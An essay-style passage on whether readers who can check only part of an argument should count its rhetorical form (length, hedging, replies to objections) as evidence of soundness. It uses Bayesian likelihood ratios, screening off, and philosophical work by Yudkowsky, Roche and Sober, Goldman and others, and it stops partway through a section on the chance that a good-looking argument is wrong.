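# Why limited evaluators can treat an argument's form as evidence

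## What it means to treat an argument's form as evidence

Most people who judge an argument have checked only part of it. They run out of time, can't follow the mathematics, or can't tell whether a quoted figure is right. They can still see features of its form, such as how long it is, how sure it sounds, and whether it mentions the other side. Philosophers, psychologists and essayists disagree about whether these features should affect how much such a reader trusts the argument. The same question comes up for AI systems, which now write and grade arguments.

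A reader has ten minutes for a forty-page case that a city should replace its water pipes now rather than in ten years. They can follow about a third of it, including the history and the cost tables but not the corrosion modelling, and they find no mistakes in the part they understand. They also notice that the author answers the obvious objections and says openly which estimates are shakiest. Neither observation directly shows whether the corrosion model is right, though each may be weak evidence that it is, or no evidence at all. A suspicious reader might even count them against the author, since someone trying to get a bad model past a hurried official would do the same things.

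### Content, form and soundness

An argument consists of premises, a conclusion, and an inference from one to the other. Formal and informal logicians share that picture, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic*. An argument's *content* is its premises and the support they give its conclusion. Its *form* is its rhetorical form: whatever a reader can pick out without judging whether the premises are true or the steps follow. Length, tone, hedging, amount of detail, the kinds of appeal it makes and the way it treats objections all belong to form. A reader can count the hedges in a proof they don't understand. (The author's name and credentials are a separate matter, though much of the reasoning about them carries over.)

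Logicians use "form" differently. They find an argument's logical form by replacing the words for particular things and properties with letters and keeping words like "all" and "no". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives the pattern "All A are B; no B are C; therefore, no A are C". Any argument with that pattern is valid, meaning that its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false. Logical form counts as content here, because checking validity means checking whether an argument's steps follow, which is half of what a content check is for.

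Evaluating an argument also means checking whether its premises are true. A deductive argument, which aims to guarantee its conclusion, is *sound* if it is valid and its premises are true. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, the premises are that all toasters are made of gold and that everything made of gold is a time-travel device, and the conclusion is that all toasters are time-travel devices. This argument is valid because the conclusion follows from the premises, but unsound because the premises are false.

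The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on informal logic describes a looser counterpart to deductive soundness for everyday reasoning, in which a good argument has acceptable premises and a conclusion that follows from them, even if only as likely or plausible. Similarly, an argument is sound in the broad sense if its premises are true and support the conclusion as strongly as the author claims. If the evidence warrants only "probably", an author who concludes "probably" has a sound argument, but one who concludes "certainly" does not. Hedging is therefore part of an argument's content, because it changes the claim, and also part of its form, because a reader can spot it at a glance.

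The treatment of objections is also partly form and partly content. The philosopher Ralph Johnson holds that premises offered for a conclusion are only the core of an argument, and that it becomes an argument in the full sense when it also deals with objections and rival positions. If Johnson is right, a full check of the water-pipe document must examine its replies to objections. Anyone who skims the document can see that the author replies to the obvious objections, but the reader with ten minutes may have no idea whether the replies succeed, which is a matter of content.

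An unsound argument can also have a true conclusion. In another example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the premises are that every pope lives at the Vatican and that John Paul II lives there, and the conclusion is that he is a pope. Every statement in it was true during John Paul II's papacy. The argument is still unsound, because the same pattern leads from "all basketballs are round" and "the Earth is round" to the conclusion that the Earth is a basketball. So a reader who decides that the water-pipe argument is unsound should go back to roughly what they would have believed without the document, rather than conclude that the pipes are fine.

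A *limited evaluator* is a person or machine that lacks the time, knowledge or reasoning power to check an argument completely. The economist Herbert Simon introduced the related term "bounded rationality" in the 1950s for choice by agents with the information and computing capacity that real organisms have. Standard probability theory, by contrast, requires logical omniscience, which means certainty of every logical truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* relays the statistician Leonard Savage's complaint that someone who must bet on a remote digit of pi would have to compute the digit to comply with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. The water-pipe reader is in a similar position. Whether the model follows from the assumptions is already fixed, and the reader could in principle work it out, but not in the time available.

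Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, similarly assumes that time, cost or ability will keep a novice from becoming an expert before they have to choose between rival specialists. He then asks what the novice can justifiably believe. His assumption rules out the reply that the reader should simply learn corrosion modelling.

### How much a feature is worth

Something is evidence for a hypothesis if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. The *likelihood ratio* measures how many times more likely it is. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Introduction to Bayes' rule* (2016) gives the example of a medical test. One patient is sick for every four who are healthy, so the prior odds of sickness are 1 : 4. The test comes back positive for 90% of sick patients and 30% of healthy ones, so the likelihood ratio is 3. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives odds of 3 : 4 for a patient who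 tests positive, which means a positive result raises the probability of sickness from 20% to about 43%.

Now replace the patients with policy documents. Suppose one in five is sound, which again gives odds of 1 : 4, and suppose that 60% of the sound ones openly mark their weak points while 30% of the unsound ones do. (These numbers are invented.) The feature is twice as common among sound arguments as among unsound ones, so its *form ratio* is 2:

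prior odds × form ratio = 1/4 × 2 = 1/2

Odds of 1 : 2 are a probability of one in three. The absence of marked weak points is also evidence. It occurs in 40% of sound documents and 70% of unsound ones, so a reader who finds no weak points marked should lower the probability that the document is sound from 20% to 12.5%. If marking were equally common in both groups, the ratio would be 1 and the reader should not change the estimate, even if the candour felt reassuring.

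A likelihood ratio measures how much the evidence should change a reader's estimate, but the final probability also depends on the starting one. In an MIT OpenCourseWare example, a genetic disorder called Marfan syndrome affects one person in 15,000. A certain eye feature is ten times as common among people with the syndrome as among people without it, which is strong evidence by most standards. Yet someone with the feature still has only about a 1 in 1,500 chance of having the syndrome. Similarly, an argument with good form is still probably unsound if it comes from a source that almost never produces sound ones.

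The effect on the conclusion is weaker still, because the conclusion can be true even if the argument is unsound. Suppose the pipes certainly need early replacement if the water-pipe argument is sound, and need it 40% of the time when such arguments are unsound. Raising the probability of soundness from 20% to 33% then raises the probability of the conclusion from 52% to 60%. This shift is modest but may be enough to decide whether the city pays for a proper review.

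People do respond to an argument's form, and those who know least about the subject seem to respond most. In *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion* (1985), Wood, Kallgren and Preisler asked 120 psychology students to list their beliefs about preserving the environment and what they had done about it. A week or two later, each student read an interview in which a supposed biology graduate student argued against preservation. The arguments were either strong or weak, and each set came in a short version and one about twice as long with essentially the same information.

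The students who had listed least moved further when the text was longer. On a 15-point scale, where a higher score meant less support for preservation, they averaged 4.9 after long strong arguments and 3.6 after short strong ones, and 5.9 after long weak arguments and 4.2 after short weak ones. Length made little difference to the students who had listed most. They responded to the quality of the arguments, averaging about 4.0 after strong ones and 2.8 after weak ones. The difference between the groups is less certain than these averages suggest, because the direct test of whether length mattered more to the less informed students fell short of statistical significance. Those students did rate the strong arguments as more valid than the weak ones, but the strong arguments didn't move their opinions further.

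Wood and colleagues suggest that people may learn to treat length as a sign of strength if the strong arguments they have met tended to be longer and more detailed. In the terms above, they would believe that length has a form ratio greater than 1. This belief was false in the experiment because the researchers gave strong and weak arguments the same mix of lengths. But an experiment that fixes the ratio in advance cannot show whether the belief is also false of the editorials, reports and lectures from which the students would have learned it.

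### Screening off

The water-pipe reader noticed two features, and can multiply their ratios only if each feature would be just as informative to someone who already knew about the other. If answering the obvious objections also has a ratio of 2, multiplying gives 4 and raises the odds to 1 : 1. That probably overstates the evidence. Careful authors tend to do both, so once the reader has seen one sign of care, the second is less informative. The same applies to combining form with a content check. The reader has already found no mistake in the third of the argument they could follow, so form should count only for what it adds to that result.

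Another essay by Yudkowsky, *Argument Screens Off Authority*, contains an example of a second piece of evidence that adds nothing. Suppose one fact would make a hypothesis 90% probable and another would make it 9% probable. These two numbers don't determine how probable the hypothesis is given both facts, because the facts may depend on each other.

Let the hypothesis be that the pavement is slippery. A sprinkler runs for ten minutes at a time, and the pavement is slippery from one minute after it starts until just after it stops. Someone who knows the sprinkler is running should therefore think it 90% likely that the pavement is slippery. The sprinkler is on for 10% of the night, so someone who knows only that it is night should say 9%, which is 90% of 10%. And someone who knows both facts should say 90%. Night affects the pavement only by way of the sprinkler, so once the state of the sprinkler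 is known, the hour has nothing left to contribute:

P(slippery | sprinkler, night) = P(slippery | sprinkler)

The sprinkler *screens off* the night from the pavement. In general, C screens off F from S when P(S | C, F) = P(S | C), so that anyone who knows C can learn F without changing their estimate of S. For an argument, C would be its content, F its form and S its soundness.

The term goes back to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, whose book *The Direction of Time* came out in 1956, after his death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) illustrates it with a barometer. A drop in air pressure causes both the falling mercury and the storm that often follows, so the falling mercury can be evidence of a storm without causing it. If the pressure drops and a broken barometer fails to register it, a storm is just as likely as with a working one.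 An argument's form can be evidence in the same way. Marking an estimate as weak doesn't make a corrosion model correct, but the same careful habits might produce both the marking and a correct model.

A barometer is still useful to someone who doesn't already know the air pressure. Similarly, suppose the sprinkler runs more often at night than by day, and a person indoors hears a faint hiss that might be the sprinkler or might be traffic. That person should still look at the clock, because the sprinkler is a more likely source of the noise at night. Screening off can also fail if the two things have a connection that bypasses the one in the middle, which the definition on the forum LessWrong allows for. If night also brought dew, the hour would matter even to someone watching the sprinkler run.

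### Where the views part

There are three views on what the reader of the water-pipe document should do. Some people apply Yudkowsky's view of a speaker's authority to form, and say that a complete check of the content screens off the form, so the reader should concentrate on the content. Defenders of form reply that nobody can make a complete check in ten minutes, and that form can still be informative about the pages the reader couldn't follow, so the reader should give it as much weight as its likelihood ratio warrants. Sceptics think that ratio is too close to 1, or too easy for writers to manipulate, for a limited evaluator to rely on it. Scott Alexander gives a blunt version of this worry in his Slate Star Codex essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, where he argues that someone who finds false arguments just as convincing as true ones gets no evidence from convincingness and should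 stick with what they believed before. These positions overlap more than their defenders' tone suggests, and the remaining disagreements are narrower. One is whether even an ideal reasoner, who makes no errors but may lack facts, could ignore form altogether. Another is the empirical question of how well form tracks soundness in texts whose claims were later tested. Stronger AI complicates both, since it may make checking so easy that nobody needs form, or polished writing so easy to produce that form is no longer informative. It is also unclear whether the case for form extends to moral arguments, since people rarely agree afterwards on which ones were sound.

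## The view that a complete check makes form irrelevant

Someone who has verified every line of a proof has no reason to trust it less because the author can't spell. People who think a complete check makes form irrelevant extend this to arguments in general. They borrow their reasoning from Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Argument Screens Off Authority*, which is about who is speaking rather than how they write.

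### Authority and argument

Yudkowsky compares two pairs of speakers. Barry is a famous geologist, and Charles is a fourteen-year-old with a long arrest record. They make equally surprising claims about rocks and give no reasons. A listener called Arthur thinks Barry's claim is 90% likely to be true and Charles's 10%. David and Ernie each make a surprising claim about physics. David gives a detailed explanation with references, while Ernie's explanation contains several leaps of faith. Each says his explanation is the best he could give to anyone. Arthur again assigns 90% to David's claim and 10% to Ernie's.

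Authority and argument look like equally strong evidence until Arthur learns what he was missing about each pair. Barry and Charles present equally good, full technical cases whose references check out, and David and Ernie turn out to have roughly the same credentials. According to Yudkowsky, Barry now has at best a minor advantage over Charles, but David keeps his large advantage over Ernie. The speaker's authority adds very little once someone fully knows the argument, but the argument is still worth hearing when they already know the speaker's authority.

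Yudkowsky accounts for the difference with a causal chain:

truth → goodness of the argument → expert belief

If a claim is true, good arguments for it tend to exist, and experts who come across them change their minds. An outsider who sees that the experts believe the claim can reason backwards. There are probably good arguments for it, even if the outsider has no idea what they are, and so it is probably true. But in this diagram the only route from the truth to the experts' belief runs through the argument. Once Arthur knows how good the argument is, the belief tells him nothing more, just as the hour tells nothing more to someone who can see the sprinkler running:

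P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument)

A commenter on the essay objects that Yudkowsky has assumed this asymmetry instead of demonstrating it, and that rearranging some words would give an equally plausible argument that authority screens off evidence. Another commenter replies that causation runs in only one direction, because evidence often changes experts' beliefs but their beliefs never change the evidence.

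That is a good reason to draw the arrows as Yudkowsky does, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because authority can screen off argument even with the arrows pointing that way. Suppose an expert has considered all the available evidence, reasons without error and reports a probability of exactly 83%. Someone who knows all this should also say 83%, and hearing an argument the expert had already weighed shouldn't change their estimate. So the chain guarantees that argument screens off authority, but authority screens off argument only when the expert is nearly perfect, and real experts aren't. Form is less able than authority to screen off argument, since nobody thinks an argument's length and tone could sum up everything in it.

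### From authority to form

The argument in Yudkowsky's essay can easily be extended to form, though the essay doesn't do so. Suppose Charles's case is rambling, overconfident and full of spelling mistakes, while Barry's is written in excellent scholarly prose. If Arthur has checked both completely and found them equally good, it is hard to see why the prose should matter.

The causal story has to change slightly. An expert's belief is an effect of the argument, whereas an author's tone usually isn't. As with the barometer and the storm, a common cause is more plausible, in this case the author's care. But that care can make an argument sound only through its content, meaning the premises the author chose and the way they support the conclusion. Someone who knows the content completely, including whether the premises are true, therefore learns nothing more about soundness from the form:

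P(sound | content, form) = P(sound | content)

This result is nearly trivial and doesn't depend on the causal story. A complete check establishes whether the argument is sound, and if the check is also infallible, the probability of soundness is then 0 or 1. If the check finds a fatal mistake, the odds of soundness are zero, and they stay at zero even if the form ratio is a thousand.

The city, however, mostly wants to know whether its pipes need replacing, and a complete check of the document may not settle that. If the check finds a mistake in the corrosion model, the argument is unsound whatever its form. But the author may have read inspection reports or talked to repair crews, and left that out because it was hard to put in a table. Authors who know more might be more likely to mark their weak points.

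In the invented numbers used earlier, 30% of unsound documents mark their weak points, and the pipes need early replacement in 40% of the cases where the document is unsound. Suppose the marking appears in 37.5% of unsound documents when the pipes do need replacing and in 25% when they don't. Seeing it then multiplies the odds that they need replacing by 1.5:

2/3 × 1.5 = 1

That raises the probability that the pipes need early replacement from 40% to 50%, but the probability that the argument is sound stays at zero.

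An argument can pass the check and still leave a similar gap. An author might soundly conclude that the pipes have an 80% chance of failing within ten years, given the evidence in the document, but other things the author knew could raise or lower that figure. If the document argues forcefully and never mentions a consideration on the other side, its form can count against the conclusion, because the author may have found some and left them out. A complete check settles both whether the argument is sound and whether its conclusion is true only if the argument is sound and its premises guarantee the conclusion.

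### What the result assumes

The equation for soundness applies only to a reader who has checked every premise as well as every step. If the corrosion model uses soil measurements from someone else's survey, the reader has to check those as well as the model. Until then, signs of care are still some evidence that the author copied the measurements correctly and chose a decent survey.

Few readers complete such a check. A commenter on the essay named Robin pointed out that, outside a few technical areas, full technical cases are rarely presented to people who can follow them, and that the arguments people present are often only a small fraction of what convinced them. Yudkowsky agreed, but replied that people seem to trust authority too much even where they can partly evaluate the arguments, so as a general rule they would do better to rely more on argument.

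That may be good advice, and one could give the same advice about form. But it rests on a judgement about people's habits. The equation can't support it, because the equation applies only to someone who knows the argument fully. Yudkowsky also named global warming as an exception. He wrote that so many observations bear on it that people who try to check the evidence themselves will do even worse than people who try to decide which authority to trust.

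The reader must also understand the material. If Arthur doesn't, Yudkowsky says, the technical arguments are "just impressive noises", and whether he believes them will depend a great deal on who is making them. Readers can't always tell whether they understand. One commenter imagines a high-school student who goes through a proof line by line and sees nothing wrong with it. A mathematician then glances at it and calls it invalid. The student should still hesitate, because the mathematician may be better at spotting steps that only sound valid. Yudkowsky concedes that it is very hard to reduce an argument to pure mathematics, and that without doing so, judging a step may take intuitions that come only with thirty years of experience.

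The conclusion also depends on the assumption that form is connected with the truth only through the argument on the page. Yudkowsky's example includes the equivalent assumption about authority. Arthur can ignore Ernie's credentials only if he believes that Ernie has given every step of his reasoning and all the support he took into account, including any authorities he listened to. Another commenter pointed out that "argument goodness" in the diagram stands for both the set of arguments that convinced the expert and the argument the expert then gives, which always differ slightly.

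Yudkowsky accepts that authority still carries some weight. Good authorities are more likely to know about any counterevidence, and hearing the evidence a lesser authority considered doesn't make up for that. He would therefore give slightly more credence to a statement about probability from the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who had fifty more years of experience, than to the same statement from himself. He thinks stronger arguments easily overwhelm this advantage, and mentions that he found a minor error in one of Jaynes's books, "because algebra trumps authority". How much form still matters depends on how much authors leave out. They may leave almost nothing out of a short algebraic derivation, but they could leave a lot out of a forty-page summary of years of engineering work.

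### The same kind of argument about explanation

Philosophers of science spent a decade arguing over a claim with the same structure. Many of them think a hypothesis becomes more credible if it would explain the evidence well, a kind of reasoning called inference to the best explanation. Roche and Sober, in *Explanatoriness is evidentially irrelevant*, replied in 2013 that the evidence screens off the explanatory fact. Let H be a hypothesis, O an observation, and E the statement that H would explain O if both were true. Their thesis is

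P(H | O, E) = P(H | O)

Roche and Sober's main example concerns smoking and lung cancer. Lange retells it with figures in *What Inference to the Best Explanation Is Not* (2020). In a large random sample of people over 50, 30% had smoked heavily before that age. Among those who got lung cancer after 50, the figure was 70%. Joe, who wasn't in the sample, gets lung cancer after 50, so the probability that he was a heavy smoker should rise from about 30% to about 70%. Suppose someone adds that if Joe smoked heavily, that would explain his cancer. (The statistician R. A. Fisher proposed instead that a gene caused both the cancer and the desire to smoke.) Roche and Sober say the estimate should stay at about 70%, because the sample already shows how common heavy smokers are among people like Joe.

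Climenhaga (2017), in *How Explanation Guides Confirmation*, argues that the equality fails even in this case. The sample is informative about Joe only if smoking and cancer have some explanatory connection, which means that one causes the other or something else causes both. Without a connection, the pattern in the sample was a huge fluke, and nobody should expect a fluke to continue. To put invented numbers on this, suppose someone is 95% sure that there is a connection. Their estimate for Joe should be

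0.95 × 70% + 0.05 × 30% = 68%

and learning that smoking does cause cancer should raise it to 70%. Climenhaga accepts that both estimates approach the observed frequency as the sample grows. With plenty of data the difference is tiny, which may be why the equality looked so obviously right.

In Lange's own counterexample, someone has stolen a jewel from a safe, and the only hair inside the safe is blond. Jones is one of several blond suspects. The police then learn that if Jones was the robber, this would explain the hair's colour, because he would have left it there. Roche and Sober (2019), in *Inference to the Best Explanation and the Screening-Off Challenge*, object that this information rules out one way Jones could be guilty, namely that he robbed the safe and the hair is someone else's. They find it strange to treat that as evidence of his guilt. Lange answers that the information also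 makes it more likely that the robber left the hair, whoever the robber was. That makes Smith, a brown-haired suspect, less likely to be guilty, and so makes Jones more likely to be. Lange's answer is stronger, at least with ordinary background beliefs about robberies. An argument's form could bear on its conclusion in a similar way, if it is evidence of how the evidence in front of the reader got there.

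By then Roche and Sober had made clear that they were defending the narrower thesis that the equality holds in many realistic cases where the background information includes frequency data. This thesis allows for realistic cases where explanation does add something. They also note that the equality is trivial if P(H | O) is already 1. Once an argument has passed a complete and infallible check, the probability that it is sound is already 1.

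Lange (2023), in *A false dichotomy in denying explanatoriness any role in confirmation*, argues that explanation plays a part in confirmation even where the equality holds. People use the sample to judge Joe because they presume that whatever makes others smoke, or stops them, acts on him too. If Joe were an extraterrestrial in a distant galaxy, the percentages would be no guide to his habits. The same would be true if someone grouped him with many people already known to be heavy smokers, even though almost everyone in that group smokes. So learning E may change nothing once the frequencies are known, but the frequencies mattered only because of an earlier belief about explanation.

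An equation about content and form also depends on background beliefs. Whether form adds anything about the conclusion depends on whether the reader already has reason to think the author included everything relevant, and that reason can't come from the equation.

Roche and Sober themselves concede the point that matters most for form, which is that screening off is not a good test of whether purely logical facts are relevant. Standard probability theory assumes logical omniscience, so if O logically implies H, adding that fact to O never changes the probability of H, even though learning it would plainly help a real person who hadn't noticed the implication. They still defend applying the test to E, because E isn't a purely logical fact. But whether the steps of a deductive argument follow is a purely logical fact, and readers of a difficult argument often can't work it out.

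In *Explanatoriness and evidence*, Roche and Sober (2014) allow that for someone who lacks logical omniscience, E might be evidence for H if it indicates that H implies O. Once the person knew of the implication, E would add nothing. The case for form has the same structure, with form as a sign of whether the steps follow. This concession is compatible with Roche and Sober's argument because they are attacking the idea that explanation is evidence in itself. They write that if people in red vests happened to get more answers right, wearing a red vest would be evidence, but no one would base a theory of inference on it. Defenders of form need only claim that form is evidence in the same way, by correlating with correctness.

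McCain and Poston, in *The Evidential Impact of Explanatory Considerations*, dispute what the screening-off test can show. In their example, Sally and Tom see ten spheres drawn at random from an urn, five red and five blue, and both estimate a 50% chance that the next one is blue. Sally also knows that the spheres would explode if anyone stored the two colours in unequal numbers. If the next ten are all blue, Tom should change his estimate and Sally shouldn't. McCain and Poston attribute this difference to Sally having an explanation of the even split. Roche and Sober attribute it to her knowledge about the explosions, and say the explanation adds nothing.

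McCain and Poston reply that this knowledge is the explanation, so it adds nothing to itself. In their view the test is only "a prohibition against counting the same facts twice". This prohibition is useful to readers of arguments. Suppose someone trusts the water-pipe document more because it answers the obvious objections, then works through the answers and finds that they succeed. That reader shouldn't count the presence of the answers and their success as separate pieces of evidence. Someone who couldn't follow the answers has only the fact that they are there, so using it as evidence doesn't count anything twice.

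## The view that limited evaluators should count form

Defenders of form treat a feature such as a reply to objections as an imperfect test of the parts of an argument a reader couldn't check. If the reader is unsure whether the argument's steps follow, defenders first need an account of evidence that doesn't require logical omniscience, which is certainty about every logical truth.

### Probabilities for questions of logic

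Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, describe two ways of not knowing what a computer will output. In the first, the input was determined by a coin toss that nobody saw, and thinking can't reveal how the coin landed. In the second, the program works out whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even, and the observer hasn't done the calculation, which would settle the question without any new observation.

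Probability theory handles the coin well but the digit badly. One of its laws is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is a 7, that is a mathematical truth, so every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. A perfectly rational agent must then be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit isn't a 7, the agent must give the claim a probability of 0. Any sensible person would say 10%, but that is wrong either way. The same goes for the claim that line 14 of a proof follows from line 13. The ideal agent gives it a probability of 0 or 1 before opening the document, so nothing about the writing could change that probability.

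The statistician I. J. Good had noticed the problem by 1950. He later used the name "evolving probability" for a probability that changes because someone has thought for longer. In chess, one of his examples, the rules already determine the result of perfect play from a given position, but a player's estimate reasonably shifts as they work through the moves.

In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking gave a reason to think such estimates can be rational. The traditional defence of the probability laws is that a bookmaker can sell anyone who breaks them a "Dutch book", a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. But when the bets are about logic, the bookmaker may only need to know something the bettor doesn't. A bettor who treats the digit as 10% likely to be a 7 will lose to a bookmaker who has computed it, but because the bettor is uninformed, not irrational. Hacking therefore required certainty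 only about the logical truths a person knows to be true. Anything they can't yet rule out remains possible for them, even if a better logician could rule it out.

Hacking's proposal permits an estimate of 10% but doesn't explain why 10% is better than 60%. Garrabrant and colleagues try to explain that with an imaginary stock market. Each statement in a formal language has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it's false, and the share's price is the reasoner's probability for the statement. Meanwhile, a slow process generates theorems. The prices meet their standard if no trading strategy that a computer can run reasonably fast (in polynomial time) makes unlimited profits while risking a limited amount.

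They prove that an algorithm can meet this standard, and that its prices reflect many patterns long before proofs are available. If there is no quick way to predict distant digits of pi, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" settles near 10 cents. This fits a principle they trace to Savage, that someone who knows nothing more specific about a logical claim should give it a probability equal to the share of similar claims that turn out true.

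Similar claims could include those about arguments that look alike. Suppose that in an endless series of attempted proofs, half state every lemma before using it, and that 80% of these tidy proofs are valid, compared with 50% of the others. If the market priced every proof at 65 cents, a trader could make money forever by buying shares only in the tidy ones, without reading them. Prices that meet the standard must eventually differ between the two groups, unless the reasoner has found better evidence to use.

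That result supports defenders of form in principle, but it is hard to apply to a reader with ten minutes. It holds only in the long run, and Garrabrant and colleagues call their own account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The trader also gets paid only when a proof or a refutation arrives, whereas few readers of policy documents ever find out which documents were sound. They would have to get their ratios elsewhere, ideally from texts whose claims somebody later tested.

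### A partial check and one feature of form

Once a reader can assign probabilities to unchecked reasoning, they can use Bayes' rule to combine a partial check with a feature of form. Let p be the probability that an argument is sound before the reader looks at it. Let d be the *detection rate*, the share of unsound arguments in which the reader's check finds the flaw, and let r be the form ratio of some feature the argument has. Assume for now that sound arguments always pass the check, and that the check catches flaws equally often whether or not the feature is present.

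All the sound arguments pass, and so does a share 1 − d of the unsound ones. Passing is therefore 1/(1 − d) times as common among sound arguments as among unsound ones, and after a pass

odds of soundness = p/(1 − p) × 1/(1 − d) × r

Suppose that p is 50% and r is 3. The formula then gives these probabilities for an argument that has passed:

| Detection rate | Ignoring form | Counting form |
|---|---|---|
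| 0 | 50% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 86% |
| 0.9 | 91% | 97% |
| 0.99 | 99.0% | 99.7% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

Form adds 19 percentage points for a reader who catches half the flaws, and less than one point for a reader who catches 99% of them. If a reader catches every flaw, any argument that passes is certainly sound, so r makes no difference and content screens off form. People who defend that result and people who defend form can therefore accept the same formula and disagree only about how close real readers come to catching every flaw.

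Form cuts the remaining chance of error by about the same proportion in every row between the first and the last, even where the gain looks small. At a detection rate of 0.5, the chance that the argument is unsound falls from 33% to 14%. At 0.99, it falls from 1% to a third of 1%. Most readers can ignore the second change, but it might matter to someone approving a nuclear reactor design.

Readers also have to estimate their own detection rate, and they can easily get it wrong. The high-school student who sees nothing wrong with a proof may think they belong in the 0.99 row. If students like that miss half of all fatal errors, the proof is 67% likely to be sound, but the student thinks it is 99% likely. Someone who makes this mistake will also conclude that form is useless to them when it would help most.

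The reader of the water-pipe document followed about a third of it. Suppose that every unsound document of this kind has one fatal flaw, that the flaw is equally likely to be on any page, and that the reader would spot it in any part they could follow. Their detection rate is then one third. One in five such documents is sound, and openly marking weak points has a ratio of 2, so the calculation is

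1/4 × 3/2 × 2 = 3/4

which is a probability of 43%, compared with 27% if the reader ignores the marking. The marking has more effect than everything they learned by checking a third of the document. That sounds absurd, but it follows whenever r is larger than 1/(1 − d), and for a ratio of 2 this means any check that catches fewer than half the flaws. A third is probably generous, too, since a fatal flaw is more likely to be in the corrosion model than in the history of the water board.

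Real readers also reject sound arguments, usually because they misread a step. If a reader wrongly finds fault with 20% of sound arguments and rightly finds fault with 50% of unsound ones, passing the check has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 instead of 2, and failing it has a ratio of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. Starting from even odds, an argument this reader rejects still has a 29% chance of being sound, and a feature of its form with a ratio of 3 raises that to 55%. Good form can therefore be a reason to reread a step before deciding that the author made a mistake.

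### When form changes how good the check is

The formula treats the check and the feature as independent, and often they won't be. Polished prose might carry a reader past a gap that would have stopped them in a clumsier text. Take 100 sound arguments and 100 unsound ones. Suppose that 75 of the sound ones and 25 of the unsound ones are polished, which is a form ratio of 3, and that polish cuts the reader's detection rate from 0.8 to 0.4. These are the arguments that pass:

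| | Sound | Unsound |
|---|---|---|
| Polished | 75 of 75 | 15 of 25 |
| Plain | 25 of 25 | 15 of 75 |

Among the arguments that pass, 75% of the sound ones are polished, compared with 50% of the unsound ones (15 out of 30). So the form ratio after a pass is 1.5 rather than 3. Polish is still evidence of soundness, but much weaker evidence, because it helped many of the unsound arguments pass. A polished argument that passes has an 83% chance of being sound. A reader who treated the pass and the polish as independent evidence would multiply a ratio of 100/30 for the pass by 3 for the polish, and arrive at 91%.

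In general, the ratio after a pass is

r × (1 − average detection rate) / (1 − detection rate for arguments with the feature)

where the average is over all unsound arguments. Here that is 3 × 0.3/0.6. If the reader were better at catching flaws in plain arguments, with a detection rate of 0.95 instead of 0.8, fewer than 4 of the 75 plain unsound arguments would pass. About 80% of the unsound arguments that passed would then be polished, compared with 75% of the sound ones, so polish would count slightly against an argument that had passed. It would still count in favour of an argument that nobody had checked.

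Some features have the opposite effect. Numbered steps, defined terms and openly marked weak points show a reader where to look, so passing a check is stronger evidence of soundness when an argument has them. Suppose such a feature also appears in 75% of sound arguments and 25% of unsound ones, but raises the detection rate from 0.4 to 0.8. Of 100 unsound arguments, 5 of the 25 with the feature will pass, and so will 45 of the 75 without it. The feature's ratio after a pass is therefore 75% divided by 10%, or 7.5.

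So a reader who wants to use form as evidence should ask how each feature affects their own checking, as well as how common it is. Elegant sentences and numbered steps may appear together, and people may call both good writing, but one could be five times as strong as the other as evidence for a reader who has found no mistakes.

### What a novice can learn from a debate

Goldman reaches a similar position without numbers, by asking what a novice learns from hearing two rival experts argue. Some of what the experts say is *exoteric*, meaning the novice may be able to check whether it's true. Much of it is *esoteric*, meaning the novice may not understand it, or may understand it but have no way to check it. For example, a novice can easily understand a corrosion rate of 0.2 millimetres a year but can't confirm it from an office.

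Goldman calls it *direct argumentative justification* when a novice becomes justified in believing an argument's premises and in thinking that they strongly support its conclusion. A content check is supposed to provide this, but esoteric statements prevent novices from getting most of it. In *indirect argumentative justification*, the novice infers from how the experts argue that one knows more than the other, and therefore that this expert's conclusion is more likely to be true.

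Goldman's best case for the indirect kind is "dialectical superiority." Whenever one expert offers evidence, the other presents at least an apparent rebuttal, but gets no reply to their own evidence. A novice who can't tell whether the rebuttals work can still see which expert keeps answering, and the simplest explanation may be that this expert has more information or better methods. Goldman also mentions quick, smooth answers, but regards them as a far weaker sign because coaching can produce them.

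The philosopher John Hardwig described laypeople's trust in experts as blind, because laypeople lack the experts' reasons. Goldman accepts that laypeople lack those reasons, but points out that they may have other reasons to believe that an expert has good ones. He claims only that such reasons are possible, not that they are always available or easy to get.

The inference has two steps, and each of them loses something. Suppose the debate makes it 80% likely that the first speaker is the better expert. Suppose also that exactly one of them is right, and that the better expert is right in 70% of such disputes. The chance that the first speaker is right is then

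0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62%

An impressive debate performance has moved the novice only 12 points from an even split. The shift would be much larger in subjects where the better-informed side is nearly always right.

Dialectical superiority also needs an opponent. The water-pipe document answers objections, but its author chose them and could have left out the one that would defeat the case. In a debate the other side chooses the objections, so an unanswered point is stronger evidence there than in a document with a single author. The city could cheaply add an opponent by asking a sceptical engineer to write two pages of criticism, then publishing the criticism with the author's reply. The official would still not understand the corrosion model, but would have much better evidence about it.

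### The chance that a good-looking argument is wrong

Even a very small chance of a hidden flaw can matter more than the argument's own conclusion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, ask what to make of a report that puts the probability of some catastrophe at one in a billion. They point out that the report really gives the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

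P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

The same formula gave the figure of 52% for the water pipes: 1 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8.

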